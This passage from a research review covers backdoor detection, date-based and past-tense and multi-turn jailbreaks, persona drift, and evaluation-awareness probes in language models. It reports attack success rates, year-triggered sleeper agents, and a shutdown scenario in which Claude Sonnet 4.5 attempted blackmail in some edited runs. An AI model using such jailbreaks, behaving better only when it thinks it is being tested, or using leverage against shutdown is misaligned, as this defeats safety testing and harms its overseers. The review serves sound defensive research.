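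Searching for an input that switches off refusal did not work much better. An optimiser found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A variant rewarded for changing the refusal direction found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers. The best method, which recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time, measures how sharply a single token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. It is based on the idea that a trigger disconnects those weights, while a jailbreak only lowers their output.

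A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a defence that plants known backdoors in a suspect model. The activations for the known and unknown triggers then cluster together, so training the model to give harmless answers to the known triggers also weakens the unknown backdoors. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41 per cent.

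### Why a planted flaw is an easier target

Planted flaws are useful for research because someone knows the right answer. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defence that misses simple backdoors is likely to miss sophisticated ones. Successful detection is harder to interpret than failure, partly because the usual way of planting a backdoor causes other damage. In Hughes and colleagues' models, TruthfulQA scores changed by between −7.5 and +10 points, and the models became much easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. A method that separates such models from clean ones may be detecting this damage rather than the backdoor, and a careful attacker would avoid causing it.

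Planted backdoors are also easier to detect because each has one trigger and one behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues found detection easy because activations differed widely between triggered and untriggered prompts. Natural flaws may not be so distinct. The acrostic jailbreak has no secret trigger and arises from features that are useful on other prompts. Glitch tokens result from a lack of training on those tokens, so there is no added mechanism to find.

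Comparison with a clean model is the most reliable check for Lazarus, but it doesn't help detect a natural flaw, because the original model has the flaw too and every copy inherits it. Similar doubts apply to experiments on models trained to hide evaluation awareness, since a behavior trained in on purpose may be easier to detect than one that emerges by itself.

The natural flaws that researchers explained were narrow and easy to reproduce. Anyone could ask a model for a glitch token or a repeated word, see the same failure again, and change one thing at a time. This is rarely possible with failures in realistic tasks.

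### Invented buttons on real websites

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard interpretability methods on an agent that chose unavailable actions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carried out tasks on live websites, and at each step it received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. In 32.6 per cent of 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that the page didn't have but would have suited its plan.

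They first looked for the components responsible. Amplifying single MLPs could make the model produce an invalid action, but the result was a garbled string, unlike the well-formed, plausible natural errors they wanted to explain. They then tried strengthening attention heads and weakening MLPs in many combinations. The best combination corrected 8.9 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid ones. Another corrected 5.9 per cent and spoiled 27.6 per cent.

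The search for the responsible part of the input was only slightly more successful. Activation patching showed that the list of actions matters much more than the task description, but not which property of the list causes the model's errors. The source of a decision also varied from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, and it could recover its choice from that history when the researchers corrupted the list.

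Patching works best with closely matched pairs of inputs, which a live website doesn't supply. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make such pairs by deleting the action the model had correctly chosen. This led to an invented action only 38 per cent of the time, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help, because the features that best separated valid from invented actions had no clear connection with the error.

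Probes did better. One applied at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, predicted an invented action with an AUROC of 0.80. Another was applied where the model starts to name the page element, and steering along its direction removed up to 85 per cent of invented actions but turned 7 per cent of valid ones into errors. At the original error rate, 326 of every 1,000 actions would be invented. Steering at these rates would leave about 49 of them and add about 47 new errors, reducing the error rate from 32.6 to 9.6 per cent. However, an action counts as valid if it is on the list, so some corrected actions may still be wrong for the task.

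Steering along the direction can control the behaviour, but it lost much of its effect when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of structured data. The probe also became much less accurate. The direction apparently captured both the tendency to invent actions and the way this one agent's software lists them. Anyone who deployed the steering vector as a fix would have to retest it after each change to that software.

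## What models represent about time, and how that can be attacked

Researchers use "temporal awareness" for at least three abilities: getting the present date right, following how a conversation develops, and weighing near outcomes against distant ones. A model can do well on one and badly on another, and an attacker can exploit each in a different way. Someone who controls a server's clock can change the date a model receives, while a user who can only send messages can lead a conversation towards a forbidden answer one step at a time.

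### Two current years in one model

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but people may use the model for years afterwards, so the weights can't supply today's date. Many developers state the date in the system prompt. If they don't, the model can only fall back on the period its training text comes from. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University used two methods to measure the year a model falls back on.

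The associative current year comes from verb tense. The researchers gave each model the opening "In [year] there" for a range of years and compared the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, while "is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future:

associative year = the first year y for which P(was, were | y) < P(is, are, will | y)

The declarative current year is the year the model gives when asked what year it is. It is the average of the model's answers to ten differently worded prompts, rounded to a whole year.

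In an invented example, a model gives the past forms a probability of 70 per cent after "In 2021 there" and the other forms 25 per cent. The probabilities are 50 and 44 per cent for 2022, and 38 and 57 per cent for 2023. The model's associative year is 2023, the first of these years in which the other forms are more probable. If it answers "2021" when asked for the year, its declarative year is 2021, and the two measures differ.

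Across 13 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions), the associative year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, or about 10 months. It was too early for eight models and too late for one. An older method, based on how well a model predicts text from different periods, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. The associative year also stayed consistent across other sentence templates, including some that put the verb before the year.

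The two years have different origins. The developers of OLMo2, a family of open models, trained it first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated collection. Between these stages, the associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Simple counts of which tenses appear with which years in the training text also rose, so the associative year seems to come from ordinary word statistics.

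The declarative year, by contrast, was close to meaningless before instruction training. The smaller OLMo2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction training, the model answered 2023 to every version of the question. When Van Adrichem and colleagues removed every example containing a year and repeated the training, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead added 200 to every year in the data, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions makes the answer consistent, and the years in the instruction data largely determine which year the model gives.

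### How a year becomes a tense

To see how OLMo2-7B gets from a year to a tense, van Adrichem and colleagues searched for a direction w that would let them transfer the tense from one prompt to another. They took the activations for two prompts with different years and replaced the projection of one with that of the other:

h' = h + (w·h_other − w·h)w

The size of the change along the direction w comes from a real prompt, unlike in ordinary steering, and everything perpendicular to w stays the same. Changing the activation along this single direction at the last token of the year was enough to make the tense match the other year, and this worked across many layers. The search found no such direction in a model with random weights, and randomly chosen directions in the trained model did not work either.

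This is evidence that the direction can be used to control the model, not only to read it, but the direction does not seem to hold a value for "now" that an attacker could overwrite. In the early layers, the swap also worked more than 90 per cent of the time with four-digit numbers that were not dates. The direction looks more like a property of year-like numbers that later parts of the model convert into a tense.

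The researchers switched off parts of the network one token at a time and found no consistent pathway for the declarative year. The parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question. The most influential position was often the first token, even when it had nothing to do with time. They attribute this to the attention sink, which also explains why repeated words derail a model. Disabling the sink disturbs a great deal at once, so these tests could easily miss a real pathway. The tests do show that the direction for verb tense does not control both years.

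### Changing one year without the other

The contrast between the declarative and associative years was clearest in a version of OLMo2-1B that van Adrichem and colleagues had trained with the current year stated in its system prompt. They tested it with each year from 1900 to 2250 in the prompt. The declarative year matched the stated year in 332 of the 351 cases (94.6 per cent). The associative year matched in 6 (1.7 per cent) and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Without the special training, the declarative year matched in 50.7 per cent of cases and the associative year in 1.4 per cent.

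Other models show the same split less clearly. In Qwen3.5-9B, the declarative year always followed the prompt, while the associative year followed it in 1.1 per cent of cases. In Qwen3.5-27B, the associative year followed the prompt in 53.3 per cent of cases. Gemma3-4B reversed the pattern, with the declarative year following the prompt in 23.1 per cent of cases and the associative year in 39.9 per cent. The scoring is strict, since an associative year that misses the target by one counts as a failure.

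The researchers also tried to change the years in the weights of OLMo2-1B. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on instruction data with all the years shifted by a constant. In the others, they edited a small part of the weights directly to change either the stated current year or the links between years and tenses. The table shows five of the eight target years. Each cell gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

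| Target | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at declarative year | Edit aimed at associative year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning moved the declarative year to within one year of all eight targets, but the associative year matched the target exactly only for 2029. The associative year could move forwards by a few decades, but it stayed at 2020 for all four targets before 2020. Each weight edit changed the year it was meant to change, with errors of up to six years for the associative year, and left the other nearly unchanged.

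This is a practical problem for developers who want to update a model, but nobody has yet shown that the gap between the two years makes an attack easier. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not attack any model.

### What control of the clock is worth

Many open models come with a chat template, code that arranges the system prompt and the conversation into one input. Some templates insert the date from the computer's clock. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date and measured the effect on six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters.

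On four benchmarks whose correct answers do not depend on the date, a median of 6.6 per cent of answers switched between correct and incorrect when the date changed between two dates in 2024 to 2026. Overall accuracy moved by only about two points because most of the switches cancelled out. Even a one-day change switched 4.3 per cent of answers. But changing how many prompts were processed together switched 4.2 per cent, so much of this is probably general instability and is little evidence of how models represent time.

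Dates far from the present did more damage. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates and found that one in the year 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on general knowledge questions by 36.5 points. Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. They mostly failed by refusing to answer, often objecting to the date. The Llama templates list a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and moving the stated cutoff for Llama-3.2-3B removed much of the loss.

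The date also affected safety tests. Zahran and colleagues reran 786 jailbreak prompts that had all worked against Llama-3.2-3B on one date. On each of eight other plausible dates, between 67.9 and 84.9 per cent still worked. More than half of the prompts failed on at least one of these dates, but only 2.5 per cent failed on all eight. Because the test included only prompts that had worked on the original date, it can't show how many failed jailbreaks would have worked on a different one, which an attacker would want to know.

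The same study tested probes that flag harmful prompts from the model's activations. With the date used to calibrate them, the probes missed 2.4 per cent of harmful prompts. With a few dates in mid-December and mid-January, they missed 3.7 to 4.4 per cent, though they still caught the jailbreaks in the test set. With a date in 1963, they flagged 10 to 12 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with a calibration target of 1 per cent. A defender who sets a probe's threshold using one date should therefore check it with others.

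Zahran and colleagues call the date "a narrow lever" for an attacker. Someone who controls only the clock can make Llama-3.2-3B less accurate and can make both it and Mistral-Small-24B refuse more harmless requests. This can disrupt a service, but it doesn't give the attacker a way to obtain forbidden answers. Anyone who can change a server's clock can usually do more serious harm by other means.

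### Backdoors that wait for a year

The date is much more useful to an attacker who has also trained the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviour that persisted through later safety training. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite this work, together with *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* by Betley and colleagues (2025), as evidence that an adversary can set off a backdoor by manipulating the current year. The researchers planted the weakness in both cases, so the results show what an attacker with access to training could do but don't suggest that ordinary models contain such triggers.

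A year is a convenient backdoor trigger because the attacker never has to send it. If the system prompt states the date, the backdoor stays hidden during testing and activates when the chosen year arrives. The few-neuron edit that Zeng and colleagues demonstrated can also use a date as its trigger.

The research on the two current years suggests that such a backdoor would have to depend on something that changes in the input, such as a stated date or references to recent events, although nobody has tested this directly. The associative year is nearly fixed once training ends, so it can't act as a timer. If the trigger depends on the stated date, a tester can easily look for it by running the model with future dates in the system prompt.

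A trigger based on events is harder to test in this way, because telling a model the date does not make it reason entirely as if it were that date. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studied models whose forecasting ability analysts check by having them "predict" past events. When told to reason as of an earlier date, the models routinely used knowledge of later events. Testers who want to simulate the future have the opposite problem, since the model has no knowledge of later events and they would have to invent convincing evidence of them.

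### When a model rejects the true date

A model can also reject the correct date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, shortly before its release, the model refused to accept that the year was 2025. The model's training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only after it could look up current information.

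Users have described similar errors in ordinary work. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes the model's reasoning during a programming task, in which it dismissed correct 2025 dates as a likely clock fault. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events. The model's summarised reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025.

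An agent that reads server logs might ignore a real intrusion because the dates looked impossible, or reject a genuine security notice as a forgery. These are inferences from a few anecdotes, and none of the reports describes an attacker causing or exploiting the error. The Llama refusals that Zahran and colleagues measured are firmer evidence that an unexpected date can disrupt a model, but the dates that did significant damage were far from the present.

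A commenter on the forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the problem is a side effect of training against prompt injection, since attackers often try to convince a model of strange things about its situation. Nobody outside Google can check this. Still, a model that doubts every surprising date is harder to mislead than one that accepts any stated date, though it will also reject some true dates.

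A model also can't use its knowledge to verify the date in its prompt. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests when a model's knowledge ends, finds that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, where their knowledge thins out. This leaves no single date to compare with the one in the prompt.

### Requests in the past tense

The best-known attack involving time puts harmful requests in the past tense and does not need a mistaken date. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful on that request if any attempt worked.

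With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1 per cent for direct requests to 88 per cent. A single attempt was enough for 57 per cent of requests. The success rate rose from 0 to 53 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0 to 27 per cent for Llama-3 8B. The exact figures depend on the judge, and two other judges gave 65 and 73 per cent for GPT-4o.

Rewording the requests in the future tense also worked, but less well, with success rates of 61 per cent for GPT-4o and only 5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so changes of tense are not all equally effective. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations. The refusal training may have included more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may represent questions about the past as less harmful. They did not look inside the models to decide between these explanations.

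The past-tense attack succeeded 84 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini and 78 per cent against o1-preview, both of which reason before they answer, although the answers were often less specific. In successful attacks, the models first acknowledged in their summarised reasoning that the request might be harmful, then often answered because it was about history. Zhao and colleagues found similar cases, in which a model recognised harm but did not refuse, so the past-tense attack may work the same way. Applying their harmfulness score to past-tense requests would directly test this explanation.

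The verb-tense experiments of van Adrichem and colleagues show that models connect years with tenses very regularly, so the past-tense attack should not be taken as evidence of weak temporal awareness. A past-tense request works even if the model interprets the tense correctly, because the weakness lies in what refusal training has taught the model to associate with that tense.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could repair the weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested the model on harmful topics that were not in the training set. The table shows how the share of refusals in the mixture affected the attack's success and the model's answers to harmless requests on similar topics.

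| Refusals in training mixture | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair works against this attack, but stopping it completely made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The researchers did not test whether a different grammatical change would get past the repaired model.

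Developers have since replaced all these models, so the 2024 success rates are weak evidence about current ones. *PAST2HARM* (2026) extends the attack to models that also process images. It attributes the weakness to refusal data written mainly in the present tense and argues that any model with the same gap in its training data will share it. It also provides matched present- and past-tense requests that developers can use for training or testing. The explanation is plausible, and the successful fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo supports it. But the claim about any model is a prediction that nobody can check for closed models whose refusal data are secret.

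### Jailbreaks that build up over several turns

A user can also hide a harmful aim by approaching it gradually. Crescendo, a jailbreak from 2024, begins with harmless questions and then refers back to the model's own answers, so each request is only a small step from the last. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examined a model's activations during such a conversation.

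Researchers compared Llama-3-8B with a version that an earlier team had hardened with circuit breakers. This defence retrains a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to those of the original model, which disrupts the harmful answer. That team had found that circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8 per cent. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time against the hardened model, compared with 64.2 per cent against the original.

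To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes to separate the activations of harmful and harmless answers in single exchanges. The probes were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on new examples of the same kind. The researchers then took the final, harmful answer from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and fed it to the models with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The answer's wording stayed the same, so any change in the probe's classification had to come from the context.

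As more turns were included, the probes classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. Adding just one earlier exchange usually produced most of the drop. With the whole conversation included, the activations were closer to those of harmless answers. Replacing the conversation with a direct statement of the harmful aim sharply raised the share of tokens classified as harmful again.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message in the attack lacks explicit harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a region associated with harmless answers until it has completed the harmful one. This would also explain why circuit breakers fail, since they are trained to react to activations that the attack avoids.

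The researchers ran two further tests of how much the model's own earlier answers matter. In the first, they put the whole earlier conversation into a single user message, and the probe results were nearly identical. The tags that mark text as the assistant's therefore made almost no difference, which fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that tags are a weak signal of who is speaking. In the second, they prevented the model from drawing on its earlier answers when it wrote the final one. The share of harmful tokens increased in some conversations and hardly changed in others, so the user's questions can sometimes be enough on their own.

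The study shows that context changes how a model represents an answer, but not that this change causes the jailbreak, because the researchers did not restore the "harmful" activations during a conversation to see whether the model would then refuse. They also acknowledge that the probes may have picked up some other difference between Crescendo and their training examples. Longer context is an obvious candidate, and testing the same harmful answer after an unrelated conversation of equal length would help rule it out. The detailed results come from five conversations and two closely related models.

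The study measured the activations for one answer at a time and did not test for a representation of the user's gradual approach, so it also doesn't show that a model tracks where a conversation is heading.

### Drift away from the assistant

Harmful behaviour can also develop in a conversation without any single forbidden aim. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model moves from the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions in up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis. A low projection onto this axis means the model is far from its usual persona.

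Language models playing users then held conversations of up to 15 turns with each model. The projections stayed within the assistant's normal range in conversations about programming or writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models and with each of the three language models that played the user.

Drift along the axis seems to depend mostly on the latest user message rather than on a slow accumulation over the conversation. The content of that message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. In one example, a jailbreak gave Qwen the persona of a criminal, and a series of practical questions then brought its projection back to the normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful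 request in half of the runs. An attacker who relies on this kind of drift may have to keep sending messages that sustain it.

The position on the axis also helps predict harmful answers. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played a role and answered an unrelated question, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The projection in the opening exchange had a moderate absolute correlation, between 0.39 and 0.52, with the rate of harmful answers. Distance from the assistant does not determine this rate alone. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

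Steering provides evidence that the axis affects behaviour. Persona jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time on the three models, and steering towards the assistant reduced this significantly. Steering away increased it slightly. Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection onto the axis v falls below a floor τ:

h' = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

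If the floor is 3 and v has length 1, a projection of 5 gives a minimum of 0, so nothing changes. A projection of 1 gives a minimum of −2, so the method adds 2v and raises the projection to 3. The method should therefore affect normal conversations less than constant steering does.

Capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. When they replayed several troubling conversations with capping, the models also stopped encouraging a user's delusions or social isolation. They did not test capping against an attacker who knows about it and looks for harmful behaviour that leaves the projection high.

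The floor may also need to be set separately for different users. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal activations lie below the English floor, capping would alter even ordinary answers. The original experiments also used simulated users and did not include reasoning models, so it is still unknown how often real conversations drift this far.

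The conversation studies indicate that context can move a model into a state where it is more likely to give harmful answers, and interventions along the assistant axis show that this state influences what the model says. This is a different weakness from the one that "temporal awareness" suggests. A better internal record of the conversation's history might prevent the shift, but that is still an inference.

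### Stated and internal time horizons

The third ability, weighing near outcomes against distant ones, has the least evidence behind it. *What is temporal awareness?*, the introductory page of an open research project, distinguishes a model's stated horizon from its internal horizon. The stated horizon is the period under consideration according to the model's output, and the internal horizon is the period its activations imply, beyond which future outcomes no longer affect its choice.

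The project bases this on preferences over time, in which a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. In an invented example, a model halves a reward's value for each year of delay. A reward of 100 would be worth 50 after one year and about 3 after five, so outcomes beyond five years would hardly matter to the model. If the same model recommended a plan because of its benefits in 20 years, its stated horizon would be longer than its internal one.

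The project claims that a linear probe on a single layer can detect whether a model is oriented towards the short or the long term. It also claims that safety behaviour can weaken over long, repetitive sessions, and suggests that a monitor could detect a change in the model's internal time horizon before it affects the model's answers. These claims have not been peer reviewed. As the page notes, other researchers have detected backdoors and deception with probes, but this does not show that a probe for time horizons works.

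In one of the project's tests on writing code, a simple predictor that used only the function's name and inputs did as well as a probe that had seemed to show a model planning ahead. The probe may have picked up clues about the task instead of a plan. The project now compares every probe with a series of simple baselines, much like the surface-only classifier that *Excess Separability* requires.

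To establish that an attack could exploit time horizons, researchers would have to show that the internal horizon is more than a label for the topic, that changing it changes a model's decisions, and that an attacker can change it through text. The project plans to study steering and circuits, which could provide evidence for the second point. A disagreement between the stated and internal horizons is a possible warning sign, but nobody has connected it to a working attack.

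## Evidence for and against awareness of testing and of internal states

Researchers who study awareness in language models mostly use the word in a functional sense. A model is aware of something if it has information about it and uses that information in what it writes or does. This definition does not require a model to experience anything, and no experiment on activations has settled whether any model has experiences.

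Awareness of testing matters for security because developers rely on tests to decide whether to release a model. If a model behaves better when it takes a situation for a test, the results overstate how safe it will be in use. Suppose a model complies with 1 per cent of the harmful requests it takes for tests and 10 per cent of the rest. If it recognises 80 per cent of test prompts and mistakes 5 per cent of real requests for tests, testers would measure a compliance rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent, while the rate in use would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.55 per cent.

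Awareness of internal states matters because a model that notices changes to its own activations might report tampering, but it might also behave differently while researchers are steering it.

### A signal for being tested

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal of being tested in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of short prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, then scored other prompts by projecting their activations onto it.

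They tested the direction on real users' messages from WildChat and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, the direction separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.7, a modest threshold, in at least one layer, but in some layers the AUROC fell below 0.5.

The models almost never stated that they were being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers per model to MASK questions, and another language model scored each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the tested model adapted its behaviour to the test). At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers scored 0, and at most 0.2 per cent scored 2 or 3.

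The internal score also did little to predict which prompts would lead to such statements. The rank correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. Part of this follows from the rarity of the statements. If a share p of the answers shows any awareness, and a perfect probe ranks all of them above the rest, the correlation is only about

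√(3p(1 − p))

The ceiling on the correlation is about 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where p is 6.1 per cent, and about 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where p is 0.17 per cent. The correlation for Nemotron3-49B therefore had to be low whatever the activations contained. The result for Olmo3-32B is more informative, because a higher correlation was possible and the direction still did no better than a random one.

Steering had a clearer effect. Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side in four of the models, and the average score for stated awareness rose in three of them, Olmo3-7B, Olmo3-32B and Qwen3-8B. It rose by up to about 0.7 points in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes. But it came from prompts that mention an evaluator, and adding a direction for any topic tends to make a model write about that topic. The result doesn't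 show that the same direction becomes active, and changes behaviour, when a model is given an ordinary test.

For the two Olmo3 models, the researchers also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The base models already separated tests from user messages. Training on example conversations improved the separation and shifted the direction, which hardly changed in later stages. The 32-billion-parameter model stated awareness of being tested in 0.9 per cent of answers as a base model and in 6.1 per cent after the final stage.

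### Does the probe detect a test or a test's format?

Benchmark questions often have lettered options or a fixed layout, unlike chat messages, so a probe can separate tests from ordinary use by detecting only their format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by varying purpose and format separately. The study used a language model to rewrite ordinary chat messages as benchmark questions, and took opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as test items that look like conversation.

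The table shows the share of each group that two kinds of probe classified as tests. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted which prompts were tests.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary chat | Chat rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
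| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output depended almost entirely on the prompt's format. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the chat messages. Formal language can't explain it either, since rewriting chat in an academic tone without changing its structure had almost no effect.

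Devbunova takes the paired probe's success as a sign that models encode a prompt's purpose as well as its format, and does not claim that they lack evaluation awareness. But that success is open to a similar objection. The conversational test items all came from one dataset, and the prompts used to test the probe came from the same four groups as those used to train it. The paired probe could have learned to recognise each source, as a classifier did in Fomin's study of injection probes. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test. This is surprising if the paired probe detects tests in general, but the model may not have taken those prompts for tests.

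The objection applies only partly to Heidari and colleagues. They learned their direction from the 16 pairs, which state the situation in words, rather than from benchmark formats. But they tested it by comparing WildChat with MASK, which differ in style as well as purpose. A comparison with random directions can't rule out an effect of style, because a random direction wouldn't be expected to track style either.

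### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

A probe needs labelled examples, and it can learn their format if the format differs between labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which needs no labelled examples. The lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later.

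To build it for a given layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation h at one token changes the final activations at that token and all later ones. They average the result over tokens and over a thousand ordinary texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The matrix J then stands in for all the remaining layers:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging separates a general tendency to mention a concept from how a single text uses it. The method also gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, which researchers can add to an activation or remove from it.

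Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated office. The model, acting as an assistant with access to e-mail, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

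Without the edit, the model stated that the scenario was a test in 71 per cent of runs and never attempted blackmail. With the edit, it said so in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7 per cent. In most of the edited runs, it still declined and gave ethical reasons.

The edit was almost certain to reduce the statements, because it removed the directions for the words the model would use to make them. The 13 blackmail attempts are better evidence that recognising the test had influenced the model's behaviour. But words such as "fake" and "sham" may help a model judge dishonesty as well as recognise a staged scene, so the edit could also have weakened an ethical judgement. The runs also all used variants of one scenario.

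The effect varies a good deal between studies. According to the review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The invented compliance rates of 1 and 10 per cent could therefore be far too pessimistic for one model and about right for another.

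### A model trained to hide what it recognises

If a new model mentions tests less often than the last one, it may recognise fewer of them, or it may recognise just as many without mentioning them. Donnelly and colleagues call the second possibility unverbalized evaluation awareness. Asking the model doesn't settle which is true, because the question itself may prompt the recognition. Knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark doesn't settle it either, since the model may have taken the prompt for an ordinary request.

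Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to visibly mark its answers when it believed it was being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to stop mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning. The researchers could then label each prompt by whether the sign appeared in the answer, and check whether other methods could predict that label from the model's activations.

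The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as a member of the invented family, with or without a further statement about its situation.

| Prompts | No further statement | Told it is a test | Told it is deployed | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
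| WildChat (real users) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is good evidence that the sign depends on more than format. The MMLU questions kept their lettered options, yet the sign nearly disappeared when the system prompt stated they were not a test. Without such a statement, the model relied mainly on cues that a prompt was an exam question. It rarely marked harmful requests, although the original model's reasoning sometimes described these as possible tests.

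The researchers compared ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation in words. They built every method on the original model, so that none could learn what the sign meant. The median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.661 for the best probe, 0.717 for the best lens scoring method, and 0.632 for the best oracle. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from many variants on the same test data. On one of the four sets, none of the three did clearly better than guessing.

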